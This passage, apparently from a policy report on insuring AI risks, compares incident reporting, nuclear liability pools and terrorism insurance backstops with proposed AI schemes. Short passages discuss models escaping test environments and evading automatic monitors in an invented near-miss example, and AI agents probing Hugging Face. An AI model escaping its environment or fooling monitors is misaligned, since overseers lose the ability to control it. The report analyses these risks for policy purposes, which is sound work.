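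Anonymous reporting is meant to reduce the fear of blame. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that the pilot reported promptly. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar system for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), open to individual employees as well as companies.

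The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, also wants an AI incident database at NIST, modeled on aviation's. Its paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) calls the database the cheapest of four proposals and expects it to supply the missing figures on how often losses occur and how large they are. Voluntary reports are poorly suited to that. Nobody knows what fraction of incidents people report, so the number of reports doesn't show how often incidents occur, and a pilot's report of a near collision doesn't include a loss amount. Voluntary reports are better at revealing unfamiliar hazards. Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so a detailed report could identify the company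 even without its name.

Trout and colleagues doubt that any voluntary system will get developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation, and they conclude that governments must compel some disclosure. Yet the mandate they recommend covers only severe incidents, so reporting most near misses would remain voluntary. They model it on the American rule that listed companies must disclose material cyber incidents. Companies that must publish also tend to have lawyers write the disclosures, which can comply with the law while explaining very little.

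A safe harbour can make fuller reports less risky for companies by preventing victims from using the reports in court. Congress gave companies liability protection of this kind in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. The main danger is drafting the protection too broadly. A law that protects only the report leaves the company liable for the harm, which the victim can still prove from logs and witnesses. But if the law shields the company from liability for whatever it reports, the company can report harm instead of taking care to prevent it. Safe harbours also have to last. Trout and colleagues say that Congress has repeatedly let the 2015 law lapse, leaving the organisations that depend on it unsure whether they can keep doing so.

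Insurers could also act without waiting for a law. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, while the policyholder still has a strong reason to cooperate. This suits claims for a company's own losses, such as a deleted database. It suits liability claims less well, because the insurer would have to pay more if a frank report reached the victim's lawyers. An insurer could postpone the report until the case closes, but this would cause a delay like the anaesthetists'.

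### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and EU rules also cover incidents at providers of general-purpose models. Trout and colleagues note that much of this information will go only to regulators. Reports on high-risk systems may also arrive late, because a law in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review.

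In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, which will publish anonymised summaries. New York's RAISE Act adds a reporting duty from January 2027. Both laws concern the most advanced models, so they will provide insurers with little information about systems such as a retailer's refund agent. A 2025 federal plan proposed a centre for sharing information about AI threats to critical infrastructure, but it appears to have stalled.

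Rules on cyber incidents also cover some AI failures, such as a break-in by an AI agent. Insurers can read what listed American companies publish about such incidents, but they mostly cannot use the other information that companies must report by law, at least not at the level of detail that pricing requires. An insurer could require in its policies that customers send it a copy of any report they make to a regulator. That would help the insurer with its own customers but would not help its rivals, and the customers' lawyers might object for the reasons above.

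### Frequent failures and near misses

Sharing data helps most with failures that happen often. Suppose an insurer has paid ten claims in a year for wrong promises made by chatbots. The true yearly average could easily be half or nearly twice that. If twenty similar insurers pool their data and have 200 such claims in total, the plausible range for each insurer's average narrows to between about 9 and 11 a year. The pool can also compare customers with and without a particular safeguard, and one insurer's ten claims would hardly be enough for that.

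Claims data cannot show how often incidents occur without a count of total use. Anaesthetists faced this problem with cardiac arrests in children, and the claim files often did not explain why the heart had stopped. In 1994 they set up a registry at 63 institutions, which recorded nearly 300 cardiac arrests among more than a million anaesthetics, a rate of 2.7 per 10,000. For AI, model providers' usage data could supply the total needed to calculate a rate.

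Insurers have no claims to share for a catastrophe that has never happened. If five frontier developers pooled complete records for four years and none had such a catastrophe, those 20 developer-years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 14% per developer per year. Even that assumes next year's models are no more dangerous than past ones.

Near misses contain more information, because a catastrophe usually requires several safeguards to fail. In another invented example, developers share records of 10,000 test runs. Models escaped from the test environment in 20 of them. Automatic monitors missed two of the escapes, but staff stopped both before they did serious harm.

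The probability of a catastrophe remains uncertain, because two successes out of two are compatible with staff failing as often as three times in four. But the developers have learned that their monitors miss about one escape in ten. If a better monitor missed one in a hundred, the risk would fall by 90%, however good or bad the staff are. An insurer could therefore justify a discount for the better monitor without knowing what the full premium should be. This calculation assumes that the last safeguard works equally well against whatever gets past the first two, but a model that can fool a better monitor may also be harder to stop.

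People also have to classify near misses correctly. Caplan (1992) reports in *Closed Claims Project Subject of ASA Panel* that knowing how a case ended strongly biased doctors' judgement of the care in the anaesthesia project. If an escape does no damage, people may credit the safeguards when the cause was luck. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, since it may rise because there is more danger or because people are reporting more honestly.

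Insurers' files will contain few near misses, because nobody files a claim for a loss that did not occur. The OpenAI agents' early probing of Hugging Face might have been a useful warning if somebody had recognised it and told others. Developers hold most records of near misses and have the strongest reasons to keep them private. American nuclear operators were similarly tempted to keep incidents private, but after the accident at Three Mile Island they began to inspect one another's plants and pool their incident data.

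## Nuclear liability pools and operator mutuals

Since 1975, federal law has required each American nuclear operator to help pay for a large accident at any other company's reactor, giving operators a financial reason to inspect one another's plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* uses the whole arrangement, which combines insurance, cost-sharing among operators and a legal cap on liability, as its main precedent for AI.

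### From a state guarantee to an industry pool

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build reactors, but all the insurers together offered only $60 million of liability cover, and an accident could have cost far more. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for an accident at $560 million. The operator's insurance would pay the first $60 million of damage to the public, and the government would pay the next $500 million.

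Hanson (2021), chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, approved a draft report to Congress in *SECY-21-0072*. The report traces how the industry took over the government's share of liability cover. From 1965 that share shrank by a dollar for every dollar that private cover grew. In 1975 Congress added a second layer of cover, which operators would pay for after an accident. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the two layers together passed $560 million, and the federal guarantee for large reactors effectively ended. The first layer was then about $160 million, so each reactor's share of the second must have been roughly $5 million.

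According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025), each site must carry $500 million of cover from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year. ANI's *Insurance* describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit, so a claim in one year leaves less cover for later years.

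Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident causes more than $500 million in damage. They then split the excess equally across all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise that maximum to $165.9 million, which brings the total for one accident, including the first $500 million, to about $16.3 billion. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

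Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. ANI pays $500 million, and reactor operators share the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A company safely running ten reactors elsewhere owes $1 billion, which it can pay in five annual instalments, with a small final one.

| Damage to the public | ANI pays | Owners pay, per reactor | Annual instalments | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
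| $400 million | $400 million | nothing | none | none |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | 2 | none |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | 5 | none |
| $16.3 billion | $500 million | $166 million | 7 | none |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $166 million | 7 | $33.7 billion |

If damages exceed the cap, Congress has committed only to decide whether to provide more help, and the Act names no source for the money. Even below the cap, victims might wait years. Once payments pass 15% of the fund, a federal court has to approve a plan for ranking the claims.

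Private insurers' own contribution has fallen slightly in real terms. The original 1957 limit of $60 million is worth more than $500 million in 2019 prices, which is above ANI's limit. Almost all the growth in coverage has come from operators' promises to one another.

Those promises cost little because nobody holds capital against them. At the invented 8% return used earlier for insurers' capital, a $15 billion reserve would cost $1.2 billion a year, or more than $12 million per reactor. But the promises depend on the companies' ability to pay. Some plants belong to limited liability companies, whose parent firms do not automatically owe their debts. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report from Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined the insurance rules for such plants. The draft that Hanson approved estimates that owners could afford between $20 million and $50 million per reactor a year.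 Above that, smaller companies and owners of several reactors might be unable to pay.

An accident like the one in 2011 at Fukushima, Japan, where three reactors released radiation, could exceed that range. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American cap would be $47.8 billion in such a case, because each reactor's accident would count separately. If the annual limit also applied separately to each accident, owners could owe $74 million a year for every reactor they owned, and this might happen just as regulators were closing similar plants.

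### Strict, channelled and limited liability

Under a 1966 amendment, liability for a severe release is strict, so victims need to prove only that radioactive material from the plant harmed them and how much the harm cost, not that anyone was at fault. This makes claims easier for insurers to predict and gives operators less to gain from legal manoeuvring. However, the rule applies only when the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the NRC decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify. Proving the cause can also be difficult, since a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other cancer.

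Channelling directs the cost of all claims to the operator. If a supplier's faulty pump causes the accident, the operator's cover still pays. Victims know whose insurance covers their claims, and insurers do not face further claims from the same accident under the pump maker's and the builder's policies. To keep the risk in one place, all other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. That exclusion does less harm than the new AI exclusions, because every reactor must carry dedicated nuclear cover. The drawback of channelling is that suppliers have less financial reason to prevent defects, even when the same defect could affect twenty plants.

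A limit on liability lets insurers and investors know their maximum exposure. Power companies and equipment makers have repeatedly told Congress that without one they would probably leave the business. Victims bear any losses above the limit unless Congress helps them.

The Act's effect on how much care operators take depends on the shared second layer as well as on the cap. Suppose a company worth $5 billion owns one reactor, and an accident there uses up the whole $16.3 billion. Without the Act, the company would lose its $5 billion. Under the Act, it owes $166 million, the same as the owner of any other reactor. The Act cuts the company's liability by 97%, mostly by sharing the bill with the rest of the industry.

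In the first layer, ANI can surcharge a site that its engineers rate badly, as Trout reports. But that layer is only about 3% of the total. In the second layer, plants owe the same amount however well they are run.

### What Three Mile Island cost

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who left the area, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action by residents and businesses. The last lawsuit over the accident ended in 2003.

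The insurers paid about $71 million, including $42 million in compensation and $29 million in legal and other expenses. This was well within the first layer, and no accident since has reached the second. The scheme has therefore handled a modest loss well, but its ability to collect billions of dollars from its members is untested.

Cleaning up the plant took about 12 years and cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid for claims by the public. An operator therefore has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown even if it expects to pay its neighbours little. The NRC worried that another operator might be unable to afford a cleanup, so it now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the operators set up after the accident, sells this cover.

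### Operators who inspect one another

The operators also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. INPO gives each plant a private rating and circulates lessons from incidents. NEIL requires its members to join INPO and gives better-rated plants a discount, so an operator that ignored INPO could pay more for its property cover, or even lose insurance it needs to keep operating.

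The second liability layer gives operators some reason to pay for joint inspections. If a plant has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that exhausts the fund, halving that chance is worth about $83,000 a year to the owner of any other single reactor, which is too little to pay for a team of inspectors. It is worth $7.8 million a year to the owners of all 94 other reactors together, which is enough to pay for one. Liability was probably a smaller motive than the fear that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all operators and bring harsher rules.

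INPO can put heavy pressure on individual managers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* describes a case from *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1996 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing its warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer both lost their jobs.

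Rees and later commentators judged INPO very effective, but the accident record is too sparse to confirm this. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979. Roughly a tenth of all American reactor operation took place before that accident, so even if the risk had never changed, a single meltdown would have had about a 10% chance of happening that early. A better test would use measures with more data, such as inspection results. Trout notes that ANI's site ratings correlate with NRC reports and with an INPO safety index. This suggests that the three organisations agree on which plants are good and which are bad, but it does not show that any of them made the bad plants safer.

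Federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, which makes INPO's contribution hard to isolate. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, describes a new federal enforcement office and the NRC inspectors, usually two, stationed at each plant. An NRC employee told her that federal inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed. Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, blamed the Fukushima disaster partly on years of collusion between the operator and the Japanese government, during which self-inspections overlooked safety problems. In Rees's case, too, INPO's warning was effective partly because a regulator was there to receive it. Private inspection therefore probably works best as an addition to public inspection.

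Recent policy may test that. Nilsen describes an internal document that proposed cutting the NRC's annual inspection hours by 40% without removing the resident inspectors. Capito (2026), in *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*, welcomed the NRC's decision to "re-baseline" its inspection programme and expected savings in staff and money. If plants performed as well after such cuts, the case for private inspection would be stronger. A change in risk could take decades to show up in the number of meltdowns, so researchers would have to look at smaller incidents and trust that operators were still reporting them.

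### Whether insurers knew the odds

Nuclear insurers had almost no accident data when they began, yet Trout argues that they priced the risk well. His main evidence is a 1981 study of their premiums, which implied that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The government's 1975 Rasmussen Report had estimated one in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 NRC study of historical accidents showed that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

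Premiums give only a rough idea of how often insurers expect accidents. ANI now charges about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. If it spent the whole premium on accidents that used up the limit, it would break even with one such accident per site every 450 years or so. But the premium also has to pay for smaller claims, expenses and capital, so ANI must expect such accidents less often than that.

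Forecasts of rare accidents are also difficult to judge. By 1992, American reactors had operated for very roughly 1,800 reactor-years and had one accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. A forecast of one accident per 400 reactor-years implied four or five accidents over that period, with about a 6% chance of one or none. A forecast of one per 20,000 implied about a 9% chance of any accident. Both forecasts fit the record poorly, and we can't tell from it which was better.

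Near misses provide more evidence. If engineers judge that fifty incidents each had a 2% chance of becoming a meltdown, those incidents together count as one expected meltdown. The 1992 study may have used a similar method, since its title refers to probabilities "inferred on the basis of actual events". But someone has to estimate the 2%, usually with engineering models like those behind the Rasmussen Report.

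The premium study came out two years after Three Mile Island, so the prices it analysed may already have reflected the accident. If so, the insurers were reacting to an accident, which takes less skill than predicting one.

The official estimate for today's reactors is close to Rasmussen's. The draft that Hanson approved gives a 5% probability of core damage over ten years, presumably for the 94 reactors then operating, or about one in 19,000 reactor-years. At that rate, even if every meltdown used up its site's $500 million limit, ANI should expect to pay about $26,000 a year per reactor in meltdown claims. The average premium for a single-reactor site is about forty times as much.

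Reactors may have become far safer since the 1970s, or insurers may always have charged a large margin for uncertainty. Both are probably true to some extent. A large margin can protect an insurer from a danger it does not understand. It would also have made the insurers' apparent forecast pessimistic enough to seem well judged after Three Mile Island. Trout's evidence shows that private insurers were not naive about nuclear risk, but it is too limited to show that they could measure it.

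His narrower lesson from several industries is that insurers cope well with dangers they recognise but badly with those they have not thought of. Reactor meltdown was a danger that everyone involved in nuclear power recognised.

### The cap as a subsidy

Critics say the cap subsidises nuclear power, because operators do not have to insure against the worst accidents or pay for them in full. The cost of such accidents could well exceed $16.3 billion. Risk models for individual American plants, collected in the draft that Hanson approved, put the off-site cost of the worst accident at between $6.05 billion and $56.8 billion. The same draft puts the damage from Fukushima at more than $200 billion, while the Congressional Research Service cites press reports of more than $90 billion in damages to the public.

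The size of the subsidy is uncertain, as a rough calculation shows. At the plant with the highest estimate, $40.5 billion of the damage would be above the cap. If a meltdown happens once in 19,000 reactor-years and always does that much damage, the cap saves the operator about $2 million a year in expected payments. With the insurers' supposed figure of one in 400, it saves about $100 million. Both results are too high, because most meltdowns would do less damage than this and no company can pay out more than it owns. At a plant whose worst accident would cost $6 billion, the cap saves the operator nothing.

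Supporters reply that victims can rely on the fund and might be paid faster than through ordinary lawsuits, at little cost to taxpayers. The low cost so far is weak evidence that the government's guarantee is worth little, since a guarantee can be valuable for decades before anyone uses it. The point about victims is stronger. If an uninsured company worth $5 billion caused a $16 billion accident, its victims could collect at most $5 billion, whereas the Price-Anderson layers could pay them nearly the full amount. Unlimited liability doesn't guarantee payment either. Japan set no cap on its operators' liability, and the government still had to help pay compensation after Fukushima.

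But this reply is a better defense of the shared fund than of the cap. Congress could keep the fund and also let victims pursue the responsible company for whatever it still owned, which would give the company more to lose. The industry has objected since 1957 that investors would not build reactors on those terms.

The federal guarantee also remains for small reactors, including some of the newest designs. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not take part in the second layer. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 77-megawatt NuScale reactors, a design with no commercial operating record. The plant would need at most $74 million of private cover, and the government would pay for further damage up to a total of $560 million, so taxpayers could owe $486 million for an accident.

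### Reactors and AI models compared

| | American power reactors | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of design | Plants average about 42 years old, and most use similar water-cooled designs | Developers release new models every few months and can change those already in use |
| Knowledge of failures | Engineers can trace the steps by which a core overheats | Nobody can fully explain a model's behaviour, and the worst failures are hypothetical |
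| Number of operators | The owners of 95 reactors share the second layer | A handful of developers train the most capable models |
| Location of harm | Mostly the plant and the surrounding region | Anywhere that people use or misuse a model |
| Pace of change | Regulators approved only two plants under licensing rules dating from 1989 | The length of task that coding agents can finish doubles about every four months |

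The figure of two plants comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). Nuclear plant designs change so slowly that an inspector can use what went wrong at one plant to check another years later, but a finding about an AI model may be out of date before the next annual inspection.

A shared second layer would be harder to build with so few developers. Five companies would have to promise $3 billion each to match the $15 billion that reactor owners provide. But the company responsible for an accident would bear a fifth of that layer, compared with about a ninety-fifth for a reactor's owner, so it would keep more of its incentive to prevent accidents. Developers also compete much more directly than most electric utilities, which traditionally served separate areas. An INPO-style inspection team would include a developer's rivals, who would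 be examining its most valuable secrets.

The largest difference may be what the operator itself stands to lose. A meltdown destroys the operator's own reactor and leaves it with a cleanup bill, even if nobody outside the plant is hurt. If somebody used an AI model to make a biological weapon, the developer's computers would still work, and the developer might be able to keep selling the model. Nuclear operators can therefore share most of their liability and still have a strong reason to prevent accidents, but AI developers who did the same would have a weaker reason.

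Nuclear insurers may soon have to deal with faster change. In 2021 the NRC asked Congress to extend the Price-Anderson Act by only ten years, mainly because new kinds of reactor were on the way (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). Congress extended it by forty, to 2065. The NRC has since proposed rewriting its licensing rules (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). If the new rules bring many unfamiliar designs into use, the prices ANI sets for them will be a closer comparison for AI insurance than its long experience with water-cooled plants.

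## Terrorism backstops and a state guarantee for AI

American nuclear operators share the cost of one another's largest accidents, and Congress has promised only to consider helping with losses above the liability cap. For terrorism, the British and American governments have agreed in advance to pay part of insurers' worst losses. Both acted only after private insurers stopped selling terrorism cover. Several writers now want the United States to prepare a similar backstop for AI before a disaster makes insurers withdraw.

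### When terrorism cover disappeared

In April 1992 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Baltic Exchange in the City of London. That bomb and others destabilised the insurance market, according to a July 2022 account by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official fiscal forecaster. Insurers could not predict how often the bombers would strike or how much damage they would do, so many stopped covering commercial property against terrorism. The government feared that the wider economy would suffer if offices and shops became uninsurable, so in 1993 it and the industry set up a specialist reinsurer, Pool Re.

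The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion. Insurers and reinsurers then stopped covering terrorism risk, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Construction projects stalled because lenders required the insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *House Committee Advances Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop* (2026). Lenders wanted to be repaid if a building they had financed was destroyed. Trout and colleagues say that the collapse of cover also grounded aviation. Insurers did tell airlines within days that they would cut cover for war and terrorism, but governments took on much of the risk to keep planes flying. Congress created a general backstop only in late 2002.

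Lenders' requirements turned an insurance problem into an economic one, but AI developers do not depend on lenders in the same way. OpenAI, for example, has raised billions from investors despite having little cover for new AI risks. Businesses that use AI are probably more exposed to a loss of cover. CSIS points out that business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who cannot prove they are insured. A sudden withdrawal of AI cover might therefore stop a small software company from selling its product while barely affecting the developer of the underlying model.

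### Pool Re builds a fund

City AM's *Pool Re*, based on an interview with the pool's chief executive, Tom Clementi, describes who pays after a terrorist attack. The pool's 100 member insurers together bear roughly the first £450 million. Pool Re then draws on a £7.3 billion fund built from 32 years of premiums, £2.75 billion of reinsurance, and a £100 million catastrophe bond, whose investors lose money if a defined disaster occurs. The Treasury covers any further losses, without limit.

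Clementi puts the private money at close to £13 billion, but these items add up to only £10.6 billion. The rest is probably money that Pool Re has already paid the Treasury. Pool Re hands over half of its premiums and a quarter of its profits, which came to more than £2 billion in ten years, and the OBR counted earlier payments of this kind as a buffer to be used before the guarantee. If this explains the gap, a £20 billion attack would cost the Treasury £9.4 billion, and Pool Re would already have paid it a little over £2 billion of that.

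Pool Re has paid more than £1.25 billion in claims for 17 attacks and has never called on the guarantee. It also spends money on prevention. Its specialists visit prominent venues to work out which attacks are plausible and what each would cost, and it has helped pay for police defences against drones. Such advice helps owners who already want to be safer, but those who ignore it lose little unless their premiums rise.

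*Pool Re Presentation to the ACRSM* (Clementi, 2023), a set of slides for an American advisory committee, states Pool Re's aim of returning risk to private insurers until the government supports only the parts of the market that have failed. Pool Re could move in that direction because few attacks were expensive while its fund was growing. The OBR warned that a catastrophic attack could hit a similar scheme for cyber risk before it had built up reserves. A new AI pool would have the same problem. If it saved $500 million a year, it would need twenty years to accumulate $10 billion, and its fund would be almost empty in the early years, when the risks were least familiar.

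### The American programme collects afterwards

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) created no fund and charges insurers nothing in advance for the federal guarantee. Commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, but their customers don't have to buy it (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026).

The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes the terms of the US terrorism backstop. Before the government pays, the Treasury Secretary must certify the event as terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Insured losses from certified events must also exceed $200 million in the year. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible kinds of insurance. The government pays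 80% of losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.

Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in eligible premiums last year and now faces $700 million of terrorism claims. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all, and the Treasury pays the other $400 million.

If insured losses across the industry stay below a threshold, the Treasury must recover this money through surcharges on commercial insurance premiums. The U.S. Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025) sets that threshold at about $58.7 billion. Businesses that are unlikely to be attacked, such as restaurants, could therefore help pay for damage to skyscrapers.

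| | Pool Re | American programme |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' own share | About £450 million between them | 20% of last year's eligible premiums, then 20% of the rest |
| Fund built in advance | £7.3 billion | None |
| Price of the guarantee | Half of premiums and a quarter of profits | Nothing in advance; surcharges afterwards |
| Limit on payments | None | $100 billion a year, including insurers' share |
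| Paid so far under the guarantee | Nothing | Nothing |

The American terrorism insurance programme expires on 31 December 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it to the end of 2034. The Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two versions still differed on key thresholds the next day (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), so the extension was not yet law. Starting in 2029, the House bill would double the minimum loss for a certified act of terrorism to $10 million.

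According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues regard the American terms as a subsidy in practice and cite evidence that they have created moral hazard. Moral hazard is plausible here, but more so for insurers than for property owners. The owner of an office tower has little influence over whether terrorists attack it. An insurer can limit how many buildings it covers in one district, but it has less reason to do so when the Treasury will pay 80% of losses above its deductible. Some insurers also include terrorism cover at no additional charge, so they cannot reward careful policyholders with a lower price for it. This is common enough that the Federal Insurance Office tracks the share of premiums involved.

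Supporters can reply that the programme has kept cover available, which was its main goal. It has also cost taxpayers very little. The Office of Congressman Mike Flood's *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026) notes that the programme has never had to pay a claim. The lack of claims largely reflects how rare large attacks have been, so it is weak evidence on whether insurers or owners have become less careful.

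### Three plans for AI

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a three-tier scheme. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the rarest and largest losses. To qualify, developers would have to meet safety criteria that officials could revise as the technology changed. The pool's role is unusual because recurring, moderate losses are the kind that private insurers handle best. The nuclear operators' pool, by contrast, pays only after private cover runs out.

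The CSIS plan is closer to the nuclear model. Private insurance would pay first, an industry pool would pay next, and federal money would come last. The plan's illustrative figures, taken from Trout and colleagues, are about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. CSIS prefers this structure to TRIA's because insurers and developers would still have their own money at stake.

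CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop but introduce it in stages, because officials need data on losses to set the layers sensibly. Waiting for that data is reasonable for losses of a few hundred million dollars, but it may not help with catastrophes, since ordinary claims provide little information about them.

The law would also have to define the event that triggers payment. CSIS wants it to specify the kind of model failure, the minimum total loss and the official who decides whether an event qualifies, so that insurers and the government do not spend years in court. Clementi's slides present a similar definition as a precondition for any British cyber backstop. A definition based on the cause would be hard to apply to AI. If criminals used a model to help shut down a power grid, investigators might never establish how much the model had contributed.

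Two scholars of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think that fears about the insurability of AI will turn out to be exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyber risk. CSIS answers that if they are right, the backstop would never be triggered and so would cost nothing. That doesn't follow. A free guarantee can encourage risky behaviour for years before anybody claims on it. (Fathom, which promotes independent AI auditors, sponsored the CSIS research.)

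Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* has the most detailed pricing scheme. Developers would pay the government a fee each time they train a model above a certain size. In return, the government would cover them directly for disasters that private insurers cannot cover. Trout prefers this to reinsurance because the company creating the risk would pay the fee itself, rather than through an insurer.

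### Who would pay $100 billion

Suppose one developer's model causes $100 billion of damage to other people. The developer has $20 billion in assets and is one of only five frontier developers. The table compares three invented arrangements.

Without any scheme, the developer has no insurance and loses everything it owns. Under the terms of the American terrorism backstop, private insurers cover the whole liability and have a combined deductible of $10 billion. In the layered scheme, private insurance pays $500 million and the five developers contribute equally to a $20 billion pool. The developer owes nothing more, as under the nuclear cap.

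| Who pays | No scheme | Terrorism terms | Layered scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer responsible | $20 billion | Nothing | $4 billion |
| The other four developers | Nothing | Nothing | $16 billion |
| Private insurers | Nothing | $28 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Federal government | Nothing | $72 billion | $79.5 billion |
| Victims, uncompensated | $80 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

The Treasury might later recover some of its $72 billion through surcharges, paid mostly by businesses that had nothing to do with the disaster. Under Stetler's plan, the federal share could exceed $79.5 billion because his pool is not meant for catastrophes.

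Victims and the developer are both much better off under either scheme than under none. Under the layered scheme, the developer pays $4 billion instead of $20 billion, unless Congress leaves it liable up to the value of its remaining assets.

### The guarantee that governments already give

The usual objection to a backstop is that it subsidises dangerous activity. If taxpayers cover the worst losses without charging for it, developers will build systems they would not build if they had to pay for the harm.

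Trout answers that taxpayers already carry those losses. A government cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or to leave the victims of a major disaster without help. Britain, for example, introduced temporary reinsurance for live events and trade credit during the COVID-19 pandemic. Companies that expect a rescue may take less care or buy less insurance, which economists call charity hazard. Trout argues that if the government is going to pay anyway, it should say so in advance, charge for the promise and use the price to reduce the risk.

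This argument conflates two kinds of rescue that have different effects. Suppose the developer above has a 1% chance each year of causing the $100 billion loss, and a precaution costing $300 million a year would halve it.

| What the developer expects | Yearly value to it of the precaution |
|---|---|
| It goes bankrupt and nobody rescues it | $100 million |
| An even chance that the state pays everything and saves it | $50 million |
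| The state pays victims the $80 billion that it cannot, for a flat fee | $100 million |
| The state pays the same $80 billion, for a fee tied to the precaution | $500 million |

If the state compensates victims but lets the developer fail, the developer still loses the whole $20 billion, so it is no less careful than before. It becomes less careful if it expects to be rescued. An explicit guarantee therefore does the least damage when it protects victims but not shareholders. But the guarantee gives the developer enough reason to take the $300 million precaution only if the fee depends on whether it does, and neither terrorism scheme is much of a model for such a fee.

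### Setting a price without claims

Governments have a poor record of pricing risk. The federal flood insurance programme owed $20.525 billion in early 2024, according to an insurers' trade group quoted in Carrier Management (2024). The group was arguing against a new federal backstop for natural disasters, but the debt is real, and it built up even though insurers have far better data on floods than on AI disasters. When the government guaranteed nuclear plants, it set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed rate. Trout observes that an operator could lower that fee only by designing a smaller plant.

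Even experts' estimates for AI could differ enormously. If they differed as widely as the early nuclear forecasts of one in 400 and one in 20,000, the yearly fee for the $79.5 billion federal layer would be $199 million under the higher estimate and $4 million under the lower one.

Trout proposes to survey experts every year, including the developers, and to set their pay using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose the question is whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a given disaster. If 40% of the experts answer yes but the group had predicted 20%, each yes scores the logarithm of 40/20, or about 0.69. Each no scores the logarithm of 60/80, or about −0.29. The theory is that people who hold an opinion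 expect it to be more common than others do, so an honest respondent will expect his answer to be more common than the group predicts.

The method rewards honesty only if respondents believe that most of the others are honest, and it never compares their answers with what happens. If the experts all overlook the same risk, they can score well and still produce a fee that is far too low. Developers would also have a reason to understate the danger. Trout suggests paying much larger rewards for the survey, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second approach, a developer might exaggerate the risks its competitors pose.

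Linking the fee to conduct is also difficult. Trout recommends basing it on the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods, and his sample question covers models of a given size in general. A developer with excellent safeguards would then pay the same as a careless one training an equally large model, a fault similar to the one he finds in the nuclear fees. The survey could cover each developer separately, but the outside experts would need to know a lot about each developer's safeguards.

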